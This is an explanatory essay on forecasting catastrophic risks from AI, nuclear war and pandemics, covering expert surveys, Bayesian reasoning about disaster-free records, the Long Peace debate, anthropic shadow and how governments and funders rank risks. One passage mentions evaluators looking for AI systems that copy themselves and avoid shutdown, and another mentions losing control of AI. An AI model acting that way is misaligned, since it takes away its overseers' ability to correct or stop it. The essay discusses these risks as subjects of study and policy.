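Large disasters usually have smaller counterparts, though, and people can learn from those. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people, or doing $100 billion of damage, by 2050, and a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by then. Some panellists expected the smaller events to lead to protective rules before a larger one could happen.

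Warnings help only if institutions act on them. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several said that governance is reactive and improves only after a disaster of some size. In early 2020 a United Nations policy lead on health security told them that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Sixteen people found through contacts aren't a representative sample of officials, but covid soon proved the policy lead right. Institutions also have a better chance of learning from small failures with epidemics and cyberattacks, which come in every size, than with all-out nuclear war.

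### Why prevention gets too little

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A laboratory that publishes a method for making a dangerous pathogen pays nothing if a stranger uses it, so it has little financial reason to hold back. Posner and others have suggested correcting this with taxes or limits on certain kinds of research. Governments face a similar problem, because a country that pays to prevent a global disaster bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. Elections also weaken the incentive to prevent disasters, since voters give ministers little credit for preventing an epidemic.

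If markets and elections are the problem, one possible remedy is to give somebody the power to override them. Bostrom has argued that unknown threats from new technology are a strong reason for a world government and unprecedented surveillance of citizens, and that milder measures would probably not be enough. Cremer and Kemp worry that people who study catastrophe will recommend such remedies and that these will harm humanity. They call this danger "response risk" and say it has many historical precedents.

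Cremer and Kemp add that the people proposing the remedies are an unusual group. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of the money. Its most influential school, which they call the Techno-Utopian Approach, combines total utilitarianism with a belief in improving human nature and an overriding concern for the far future. Yet its ideas have reached a United Nations Secretary-General's report and a British prime minister. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of how bad extinction would be, and to let far more people decide which risks are worth taking.

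Their warning is a stronger objection to Bostrom's remedy than to the premise. Nathan and Hyams list gentler proposals that don't require a world government, such as reforming how companies handle orders for synthetic DNA, appointing commissioners to speak for future generations, and using existing international law. But if voters really do neglect rare disasters, more democratic control may lead to less prevention. Cremer and Kemp hope that deliberation, where people study a question together before they answer, would do better than a poll. That seems plausible, but it would need testing on risks as remote as these.

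### Priority over what?

Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously but reject the conclusion that rare catastrophes should come first. Their paper is one of the fullest statements of the present-harms critique. They first argue that once people accept that superintelligent AI is on its way, the debate turns to how to make it safe, and citizens lose the chance to ask what kinds of AI they want. They also distrust probability estimates for unprecedented events, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

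Loi and colleagues also argue that a focus on extinction is less neutral than it looks. Almost everyone opposes extinction, but calculations that can easily include trillions of future people have no good way to include dignity or justice, so those values drop out without anyone arguing against them. They add that this focus suits AI companies. If AI stays controllable, the companies' profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. The companies can therefore fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding blame for discrimination, the emotional manipulation of users or the treatment of the workers who train AI. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two outlooks can't be reconciled while one of them gives overwhelming weight to preventing unlikely extinctions.

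This objection is right about the version of the argument that multiplies by endless generations, but wrong about the version that counts only people alive now, under which an injustice that is certain can sometimes take priority over a 1% risk of catastrophe. Talk of catastrophe also looks less convenient for companies now. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and the institute's median expert saw a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's release on safety grounds by 2030.

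Loi and colleagues also think that forecasters of catastrophe overlook slower routes to collapse, in which human rights abuses erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any large threat. They admit that this bias needs empirical study. The 2026 panel did consider one part of that route, the loss of democracy. Its median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI advances rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040.

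The argument is for giving rare catastrophes more priority than they get now, though critics often take it to mean putting them above everything else. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, which many AI scientists signed in 2023, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks". A government could agree with it and still spend far more on policing discrimination.

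### How far the estimates differ

Individual estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–20% for AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These figures are hard to compare because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes.

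Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median member of a Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at around 50% before the event began. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a very similar question in 2023.

The most careful attempt to do better is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years. Over four stages, they made forecasts, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers, with prizes for good reasoning.

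Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the winner, so for any question beyond 2030 the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The theory was that someone who understands everyone's arguments is also more likely to be right. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, presents them alongside Ord's figures.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ord, for 2120 |
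|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | none given |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | none given |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | not shown | 4% | none given |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 16.7% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | not shown | 0.01% | 3.3% |

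Ord's column is for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, so the difference in definition explains some of the gap. It can't explain much of the gap on pathogens, where his figure is 330 times the superforecasters'.

The experts were an unusual sample. According to readers' comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The comments also said that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. The estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked members of the public for odds (1 in some number), the estimates were about a million times lower than when they asked for percentages. Participants who had thought about the subject for months were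 probably less affected by the format, but nobody had tested this.

Four months of argument with money at stake changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence confirming what they already think once they face less risk of an embarrassing result. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's next attempt, in 2023, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

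Timing explains more of the disagreement between the two groups. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, including a collapse in population or wellbeing, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy didn't correlate with how worried a person was about extinction,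 so a funder can't use these results to choose between the groups.

The AI results undermine any low estimate that depended on slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of AI extinction from 0.225% to 1% when assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Experts on the 2026 panel likewise put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, with an overall estimate of 5%. The 2022 experts gave 12%, but they were different people, so the lower figure is weak evidence that experts have become less worried.

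The institute has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median forecast of 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 across four leading models, and their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. But a model's skill on questions that resolve soon is no better a guide to its accuracy about 2100 than a person's is, so these forecasts add another opinion to the dispute without settling it.

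### What a funder can do with the disagreement

The eightfold disagreement about extinction from AI hardly matters for some decisions. The tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. When superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these risks, they put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded, so an extra dollar would do more good there. The tournament took place in 2022, and this reasoning holds only while the field is short of money.

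A funder's definition of catastrophe can affect its priorities more than its choice of forecasters. The superforecasters estimated that nuclear weapons are about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI is five times as likely to cause extinction. A foundation that wants to prevent mass death and one that wants to prevent extinction could therefore use the same estimates and fund different programmes.

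When the alternative is something like malaria nets, the decision depends on how high the estimates are, and a funder can work out the probability at which its choice would change. In the health ministry's case, screening beats the laboratories only if the yearly chance of an epidemic is above 1 in 1,250. If all serious estimates fall on the same side of that threshold, the ministry can ignore the experts' disagreement. If they fall on both sides, it has to decide which experts to believe, and averaging is a poor way to avoid that decision. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, which is half the concerned group's figure and more than 80 times the sceptics'. Averaging the orders of magnitude gives about 1.5%. Neither group believes either number, and the funder's choice of averaging method largely determines the result.

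The remaining option is to pay for better evidence. The 2023 groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who distrusted long theoretical arguments said that a real demonstration would move them, and years of advances without one would reassure the concerned. The institute expected the answer to one of these top questions to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

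## What a good record shows about disasters that have not happened

Before paying for new evidence, a funder can use the evidence it already has, most obviously that the disaster hasn't happened. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and child deaths, poverty and illiteracy all fell over those 81 years. A funder could easily read too much into this record by treating all of it as a sign that things will hold.

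The fall in child deaths is very weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war, because deaths would have fallen in much the same way until a war happened, whether the yearly chance of war was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Only the absence of war helps distinguish these two levels of risk, because a long absence is less likely when the risk is high. The fall in child deaths would be stronger evidence if its causes also made war less likely. Pinker believes roughly this, but the claim needs its own evidence.

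### Eighty-one quiet years

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of a clean record over 81 years is 0.99 to the power 81, or about 44%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance of a clean record is about 92%.

A person's conclusion from that record should depend on their earlier beliefs. Someone who in 1945 was evenly split between "no risk" and "1% a year" should now put about 31% on "1% a year", because a record with no disaster was certain on the first view and 44% likely on the second (0.44 / 1.44 ≈ 0.31). Someone who started out 90% sure of the 1% risk should still be about 80% sure of it. The record multiplies everyone's odds on the 1% risk by the same 0.44, so people who disagreed strongly at the start will still disagree.

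| Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of 81 quiet years | Belief left in this risk, from even odds against "no risk" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 48% |
| 1% | 44% | 31% |
| 2% | 19% | 16% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 5% |

The last row gives the usual statistical limit. With no events in 81 years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3.6%, because any higher rate would produce 81 years without an event less than 5% of the time. When none of the *n* patients in a trial suffers a side effect, medical researchers use 3/*n* as a quick estimate of the upper limit on its frequency. The same shortcut gives 3.7% for 81 years. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns researchers not to conclude from zero cases that a drug is harmless.

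An upper bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the medical rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. The bound can likewise overstate the risk of nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* puts that risk at around 0.38% a year, about a tenth of the bound, and at that rate 81 years without a nuclear war would be normal.

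Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2021 that people can put limits on the risk of a disaster that has never happened. He ruled out a 1% risk of nuclear war every day, since war would then be almost certain within a year. But he accepted that nobody can tell a 1% risk per year from a 2% risk.

Many decisions depend on much finer distinctions than that. The health ministry's choice between laboratories and screening changes at a yearly epidemic risk of 1 in 1,250. Ruling out a risk that high with the same 95% confidence would take about 3,750 years without an epidemic.

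### If the risk is rising

These calculations all rely on a constant yearly risk. Suppose the risk climbed steadily from zero in 1945 to 2% now. The chance of 81 years without a disaster is still about 44%, because the average risk is still 1%, but next year's risk is 2% instead of 1%. The record is equally consistent with both cases, and anyone who thinks technology is making disasters easier to cause will say that the rising risk is closer to the truth.

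A new technology has hardly any record. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and four years without a disaster rule out only yearly risks above about 53%, at 95% confidence.

The risk may also have fallen. If nuclear war was most likely around 1962, the average risk over the whole period overstates the danger today. Either way, counting years without a disaster gives an estimate of the past average risk, and people need an argument about causes to estimate next year's risk from it.

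### The dispute over the decline of war

Quiet stretches are even harder to interpret when disasters vary enormously in size. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, explains why by imagining that Americans' heights had the same average as now but followed a power law, a common kind of fat-tailed distribution. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see a great many tiny people, conclude that everyone was tiny, and then meet a giant who completely changed the average.

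Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset finds that the probability of a war killing *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −1.53. Wars above a given size are therefore only about 3.4 times as common as wars at least ten times that size. With an exponent this close to 1, the average number of deaths per war never settles on a stable value, however much data people collect.

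In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker described a fall in many kinds of violence. This included what the historian John Gaddis had called the Long Peace, the near-absence of wars between great powers or between developed countries since 1945. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, called the Long Peace a statistical illusion in a short note, and Pinker replied (This View of Life, 2012).

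In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied that the Long Peace was a fact about the past and that he had never ruled out a future catastrophe. He also gave reasons to doubt that the peace was luck. Wars between developed countries had dropped to essentially zero, conscription and military spending as a share of the economy had fallen, conquest had nearly disappeared, and rich countries no longer planned to fight one another. Scholars had noticed many of these changes more than thirty years earlier, so nobody had chosen them in hindsight to explain a lucky run.

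This is the right sort of evidence because it is about causes. The point about conquest is much weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Pinker also conceded that the chance of war could fall while the damage from the worst possible war rose, and that it was then meaningless to ask whether the world was "safer" overall. That concession matters more than the rest of the exchange to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing the worst war.

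Taleb made his full case three years later in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), which collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The tail was so fat that the average death toll appeared to be infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb corrected for this by capping deaths at the world's population. For the larger conflicts, with deaths scaled up to today's population, the corrected average was 37 million. This is about twice the average of the recorded wars, because the worst war the process could produce probably hasn't happened yet.

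They also measured the gaps between large conflicts. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one is unremarkable. They write in the abstract that their results are at variance with the Long Peace, but in the body they say, more carefully, that the data are not evidence for or against a change.

*No peace in our time?*, a forum post, objects that the gaps are much shorter once deaths are adjusted for population. By the paper's own adjusted figures, a conflict killing the equivalent of 10 million people today should occur about every 52 years. According to the post, none has happened since the Second World War unless one accepts the highest estimate for Korea. If such conflicts arrive at random, the chance of going seventy years without one is about 26%, so their absence is only mildly surprising.

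People disagree about whether to adjust war deaths for world population at all. Clauset points out that dividing by it treats population growth in Canada as a reason to expect a bloodier war in Yemen. But a person who wants to know their own chance of dying in a war needs the adjusted figure.

In a test first published in 2018, Clauset examined how unusual the Long Peace, the period since 1945, has been. Of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, he classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. He then generated thousands of artificial histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list, so the distribution of war sizes never changed. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at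 least as long and as peaceful as the Long Peace.

That 62% covers a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. If someone had singled out the period after 1945 in advance, because of nuclear weapons or the United Nations, it would be fairer to ask how often that particular stretch would be so quiet. At the overall rate of 24 large wars in 181 years, one would expect 8 or 9 in 64 years, and 5 or fewer would happen about 15% of the time. The 15% is more suggestive than the 62%, but still well short of proof.

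Clauset also extended the simulations into the future. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. If the risk has not changed, his model gives a 43% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within a century.

The long wait mostly reflects how little we can learn from 95 wars, though people sometimes take it as evidence that peace-keeping has failed. Clauset says his results rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller, real one. Other statisticians have looked for the date of a break instead of testing whether there was one. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that date a break to around 1950 or 1965. One of those studies also found possible breaks in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994,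 which makes any single date less convincing.

### Whether survivors can trust their own history

Another objection to using a clean record as evidence is that any species that checks its history will find that it survived. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes people underestimate the rate of the worst natural disasters.

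Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a giant volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a million years and a 10% chance of leaving human survivors. Out of 200 planets, 100 would have no eruption. The other 100 would have one, and people would survive on 10 of them. That leaves 110 planets with someone to study the rocks, and only 10 of those have traces of an eruption. Observers would therefore estimate the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11, when the true chance was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as eruptions get deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past gives no reliable estimate for events certain to kill everyone. They apply this to supervolcanoes, large impacts and nearby exploding stars. The problem matters less for asteroids, because astronomers can count those directly.

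Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the figure of 5.5 is correct but that people draw the wrong lesson from it. Survivors on dangerous planets do see misleadingly calm histories, but Ćirković and colleagues leave out how few such survivors there are.

Suppose people have lived through eleven of these million-year periods and found one eruption. If the true rate were 1 in 2, about 1 planet in 700 would still have anyone on it, compared with 39% of planets if the rate were 1 in 11. Counting their survival as well as the eruption, their record is about 70 times as likely at the lower rate, so they should estimate a rate close to the 1 in 11 they observed. Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin while his dog sometimes barks at heads. If the dog stays quiet, there were probably fewer heads than usual, but once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing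 more about the coin from the silence.

The dispute is mainly about whether a person's own existence can count as evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, argues that it can, using the example of two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger at their own head and survives. If survival were no evidence about which gun they had picked, they would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, compared with about once in 1,000 for players who switch. A commenter who argued against the post later withdrew the objection.

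Thomas's side seems to have the stronger case, though he grants that his conclusion depends on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. For a disaster that would kill everyone, the person who started at even odds ends at 31% if Thomas is right and stays at 50% if survival is uninformative. The dispute matters little for nuclear war, since most nuclear wars would leave many survivors to record them.

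If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is useful evidence about natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so the 3/*n* shortcut puts the yearly chance of natural extinction below about 1 in 67,000. Nothing invented since 1945 has such a long record.

### Failed predictions of doom

Catastrophe narratives also have a record, and parts of it are poor. In his reply to Taleb, Pinker recalled people who had called a nuclear terrorist attack highly probable by 1990, then by 2000, 2005 and 2010. He complained that worst-case claims are impossible to refute because their advocates can always answer "Just you wait!"

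The absence of a disaster is stronger evidence against a forecast that gave it a high probability than against one that gave it a low probability. If the chance of nuclear war had been 50% every ten years since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would have been less than 1 in 250, so nobody should still believe that estimate. The same record is some evidence against an estimate of 1% a year, but almost none against 0.1%, which made 81 years without nuclear war likely. In 2003 Martin Rees gave civilization fifty-fifty odds of surviving the century. Those odds imply about an 85% chance of getting this far unharmed, so the record so far barely tests them.

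Pinker's complaint is fair when people keep moving the date of a predicted disaster, but not when they state a small probability and stick to it. A small probability is hard to check in a lifetime, but so is the claim that war has become less likely, which Clauset estimates would take another century to check. Funders could reasonably ask anyone warning of disaster to state a yearly probability and say what would lower it. They could also keep a list of forecasts whose dates passed without the predicted disaster.

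### Near misses

People who think nuclear war is likely often point to how nearly it has happened. Martin Hellman treats each year of nuclear deterrence as a coin toss, where tails means peace and heads means nuclear war. When he was writing, some years ago, there had been 66 tails in a row, and we can learn little from them about the chance of heads. But we can learn more if some of the coins teetered on their edge before falling, as in years when war nearly happened.

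*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes how Martin Hellman estimated the risk from crises over Cuba alone. He counted three events that could have started such a crisis: the American missiles in Turkey from 1961, a threatened blockade of Cuba in the 1980s, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. That gave him a rate of 6% a year. He estimated that a third of such events lead to a major crisis, and that a major crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.2% to 1% chance of nuclear use each year.

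The method is better than counting quiet years because people can argue about each step. But most of the uncertainty is in the last step, which is based largely on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during that crisis between one in three and even.

Surviving a near miss is also evidence that near misses are survivable. Someone who thought before the 1962 crisis that a 10% and a 50% chance of war were equally plausible should, after it ended peacefully, put about 36% on the higher figure. If there had been 20 near misses since 1945 and none had led to war, the 95% upper bound on the chance that any one near miss does so would be about 14%. Twenty incidents in 81 years at 14% each comes to 3.4% a year, almost exactly the bound from the quiet years alone, so counting the incidents adds almost nothing to counting the years. It would help more to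 know how close each one came to war, for instance whether a single officer's decision or several independent safeguards stopped it, but historians disagree about that.

Quiet years seem to reassure people more than they should. James Scouras, who studies nuclear risk, describes how concern about Russia's weapons plummeted after the Cold War and how officials moved nuclear matters far down their list of national security priorities. For the person weighing "1% a year" against "no risk", thirty quiet years would justify only a small adjustment, lowering the probability of "1% a year" from 50% to about 43%. The collapse of the Soviet Union was a good reason to lower the estimate further because it affected the possible causes of a nuclear disaster, but officials needed to revisit that reasoning whenever relations with Russia changed.

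## Ranking methods and the narrative each one favours

Officials usually report against a target, fill in a scoring sheet or run a cost-benefit calculation. They seldom work through a risk from first principles, as Clauset and Hellman did. The method they use can determine the ranking before anyone argues about it. A ministry that decides by yearly statistics will tend to fund the causes featured in a progress narrative, even if all its staff dread nuclear war.

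### Goals and indicators

UN member states adopted the 17 Sustainable Development Goals in 2015 and set 2030 as the deadline for most of them. They broke the goals into 169 targets, and statisticians chose more than 230 indicators to track them. UN agencies publish the latest figures each year, so a government or donor can see where a country lags furthest behind and send money there.

Nearly all the indicators measure conditions that already exist, such as maternal deaths, school completion and access to electricity. Technology appears mainly as something to spread, with one indicator for research spending as a share of GDP and another for the share of people who use the internet. None covers nuclear weapons or AI. The list includes deaths in disasters and armed conflict, but these figures don't measure the risk beforehand. If two countries drifted towards nuclear war for ten years, their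 scores would not reflect the danger until the war began.

Indicator 3.d.1, which tracks how well countries can handle health emergencies, comes closest to measuring catastrophic technology risk. It is based on a questionnaire that governments fill in and score themselves for the World Health Organization, which includes questions on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. A ministry that tightened its control of dangerous pathogens could raise its score a little, but only a few of the dozens of questions concern laboratories. The list covers present harms slightly better, since it includes the share of people who report suffering discrimination, but it has nothing on surveillance.

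Governments could at least count precautions, such as the share of synthetic DNA orders that companies screen, so the gap in the list is partly a choice.

Leaving some problems out of the Sustainable Development Goals may have done little harm. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies of the Goals and concluded that they had mostly changed how officials talk and had rarely changed laws or budgets. If the Goals have moved little money towards the problems they list, they have probably taken little from the problems they omit.

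### The risk register

Britain's National Risk Register starts from disasters, so a catastrophe narrative should do better there. The register is the public version of a classified assessment. The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July.

For each risk in the UK's National Risk Register, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department estimates the chance of that scenario within five years, or two years for attacks, and converts it to a score from 1 to 5. It also scores the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. After experts have challenged the scores, officials plot each of the 2026 edition's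 95 risks on a grid of likelihood against impact.

Under a method document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk is included only if it has at least about a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, or if there is credible evidence that attackers have both the intent and the means. The document also writes 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small. It is undated, and the government may have changed the threshold since.

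The cut-off is low. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 works out at roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the cut-off. The bigger obstacle is that officials could also leave a risk out because "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it", and critics of AI forecasts say that about extinction.

If a rare catastrophe does get onto a risk register, most of its size is lost in the scoring. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), any toll above 1,000 gets the top score for deaths, so a disaster that kills 1,001 people and one that kills everyone in Britain get the same score. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox called this flaw range compression, meaning that a grid can give the same rating to risks that differ enormously.

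Officials also mainly score the harm done in Britain. The 2025 edition gives a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies a 4 for impact, the same as a major outbreak of foot and mouth disease. An accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory gets a 2 for impact and the lowest score for likelihood. Presumably a leak that starts a pandemic falls outside the reasonable worst case, or under the separate entry for pandemics. That entry is near the top of the grid, so the method does rank catastrophes highly when they have happened before. The 2026 guide gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen the maximum impact and a 5–25% chance within five years.

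The grid leaves out AI. The government sorts risks into acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which wear a country down over years. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) listed AI as chronic, and the 2026 edition still does. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks using workshops and scenarios instead of probabilities. Its chapter on AI is mostly about lost jobs, biased data, disinformation and easier cyberattacks, and briefly mentions bioweapon design. Classing AI as chronic has produced an official account much closer to the present-harms critique than to a catastrophe narrative.

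In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), the responsible minister, said in *Artificial Intelligence* that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers them. By the government's definition, though, a sudden loss of control would be an acute risk. Officials seem to be moving towards that view. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents, and said such incidents could spread faster and wider than the ones governments are set up to handle. This work is overdue, since an AI policy author answered "I'm not sure" when Nathan and Hyams asked in 2019 or 2020 what would happen in a big international crisis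 involving AI.

Defenders of the register can fairly say that it exists to prepare emergency services. The government plans for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or power cuts, so its stockpiles and response teams would also help in a disaster the register doesn't list. This approach works well for floods but poorly for any disaster that leaves few people to respond, where only prevention helps.

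### Expected deaths

Multiplying probability by harm avoids the problem of the crowded top band. If a technology has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people, the expected loss is 0.001 × 820 million, or 820,000 deaths a year. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, so on this measure the catastrophe ranks above malaria. If the probability is ten times lower, the expected loss falls to 82,000 and malaria ranks far above it.

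| Yearly chance of killing a tenth of humanity | Expected deaths a year | Compared with malaria | Likelihood score on the UK scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2 million | 13 times as many | 3 |
| 0.1% | 820,000 | 1.3 times as many | 2 |
| 0.01% | 82,000 | 13% as many | 1 |
| 0.001% | 8,200 | 1% as many | 1 |

The ranking changes at a yearly probability of about 1 in 1,340. A tenfold error is easy to make with probabilities like these, since the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight. The register's grid is steadier because it hides most of the difference. All four rows get the top score for deaths, and the last two look identical.

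The totals are also a poor guide to spending, because a funder can prevent only some of the deaths. Suppose bed nets save a life for $5,000, a round figure close to the estimates of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Then $100 million saves 20,000 people. To match that, spending $100 million on preventing the catastrophe has to lower its probability by about 1 in 41,000 for one year. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, that is a 2.4% cut in the risk, which sounds achievable. If the yearly risk is 0.01%, it is a 24% cut. So the case for the programme depends on both the probability of the catastrophe and how much the programme can reduce it, and people usually know even less about the second.

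### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risk, builds that second question into its method. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and it mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It judges a cause by its importance (how many people the problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how much progress extra money would bring).

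Writers in the effective altruism movement turn the test into a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources from an extra dollar)

The three terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness can determine the ranking. An extra $1 million adds 50% to a field that spends $2 million a year and 0.01% to a field that spends $10 billion. If the two fields were equally important and tractable, the money would do 5,000 times as much good in the smaller one.

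A threat that governments ignore because it seems improbable scores very well on this test. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a short early investigation, covers the problem, the possible interventions and who else is working on it. It argues that a pandemic or nuclear war could be improbable and still have a large expected harm, and that other funders might neglect such events because they are unprecedented. It found a few small organisations working on catastrophic risk in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year.

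The British officials could drop a risk because it had no precedent and too little evidence, while the foundation saw the lack of precedent as a reason to expect good value for its money. Both approaches were reasonable, given whom each institution answers to.

Tractability was the weak point. The staff wrote that they did not have a strong understanding of how more funding would reduce the risk. They called their investigation "rather cursory" because it consisted mainly of conversations with two people in the field. One of them, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warned that published estimates tend to be too high because people who think the risks are large are more likely to write about them.

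The neglectedness test can also mislead in favour of catastrophe narratives. Some problems are neglected, and so score highly, because nobody knows what to do about them. The score also goes out of date once large donors arrive, as they have for AI, and a foundation then has to show that additional money achieves something.

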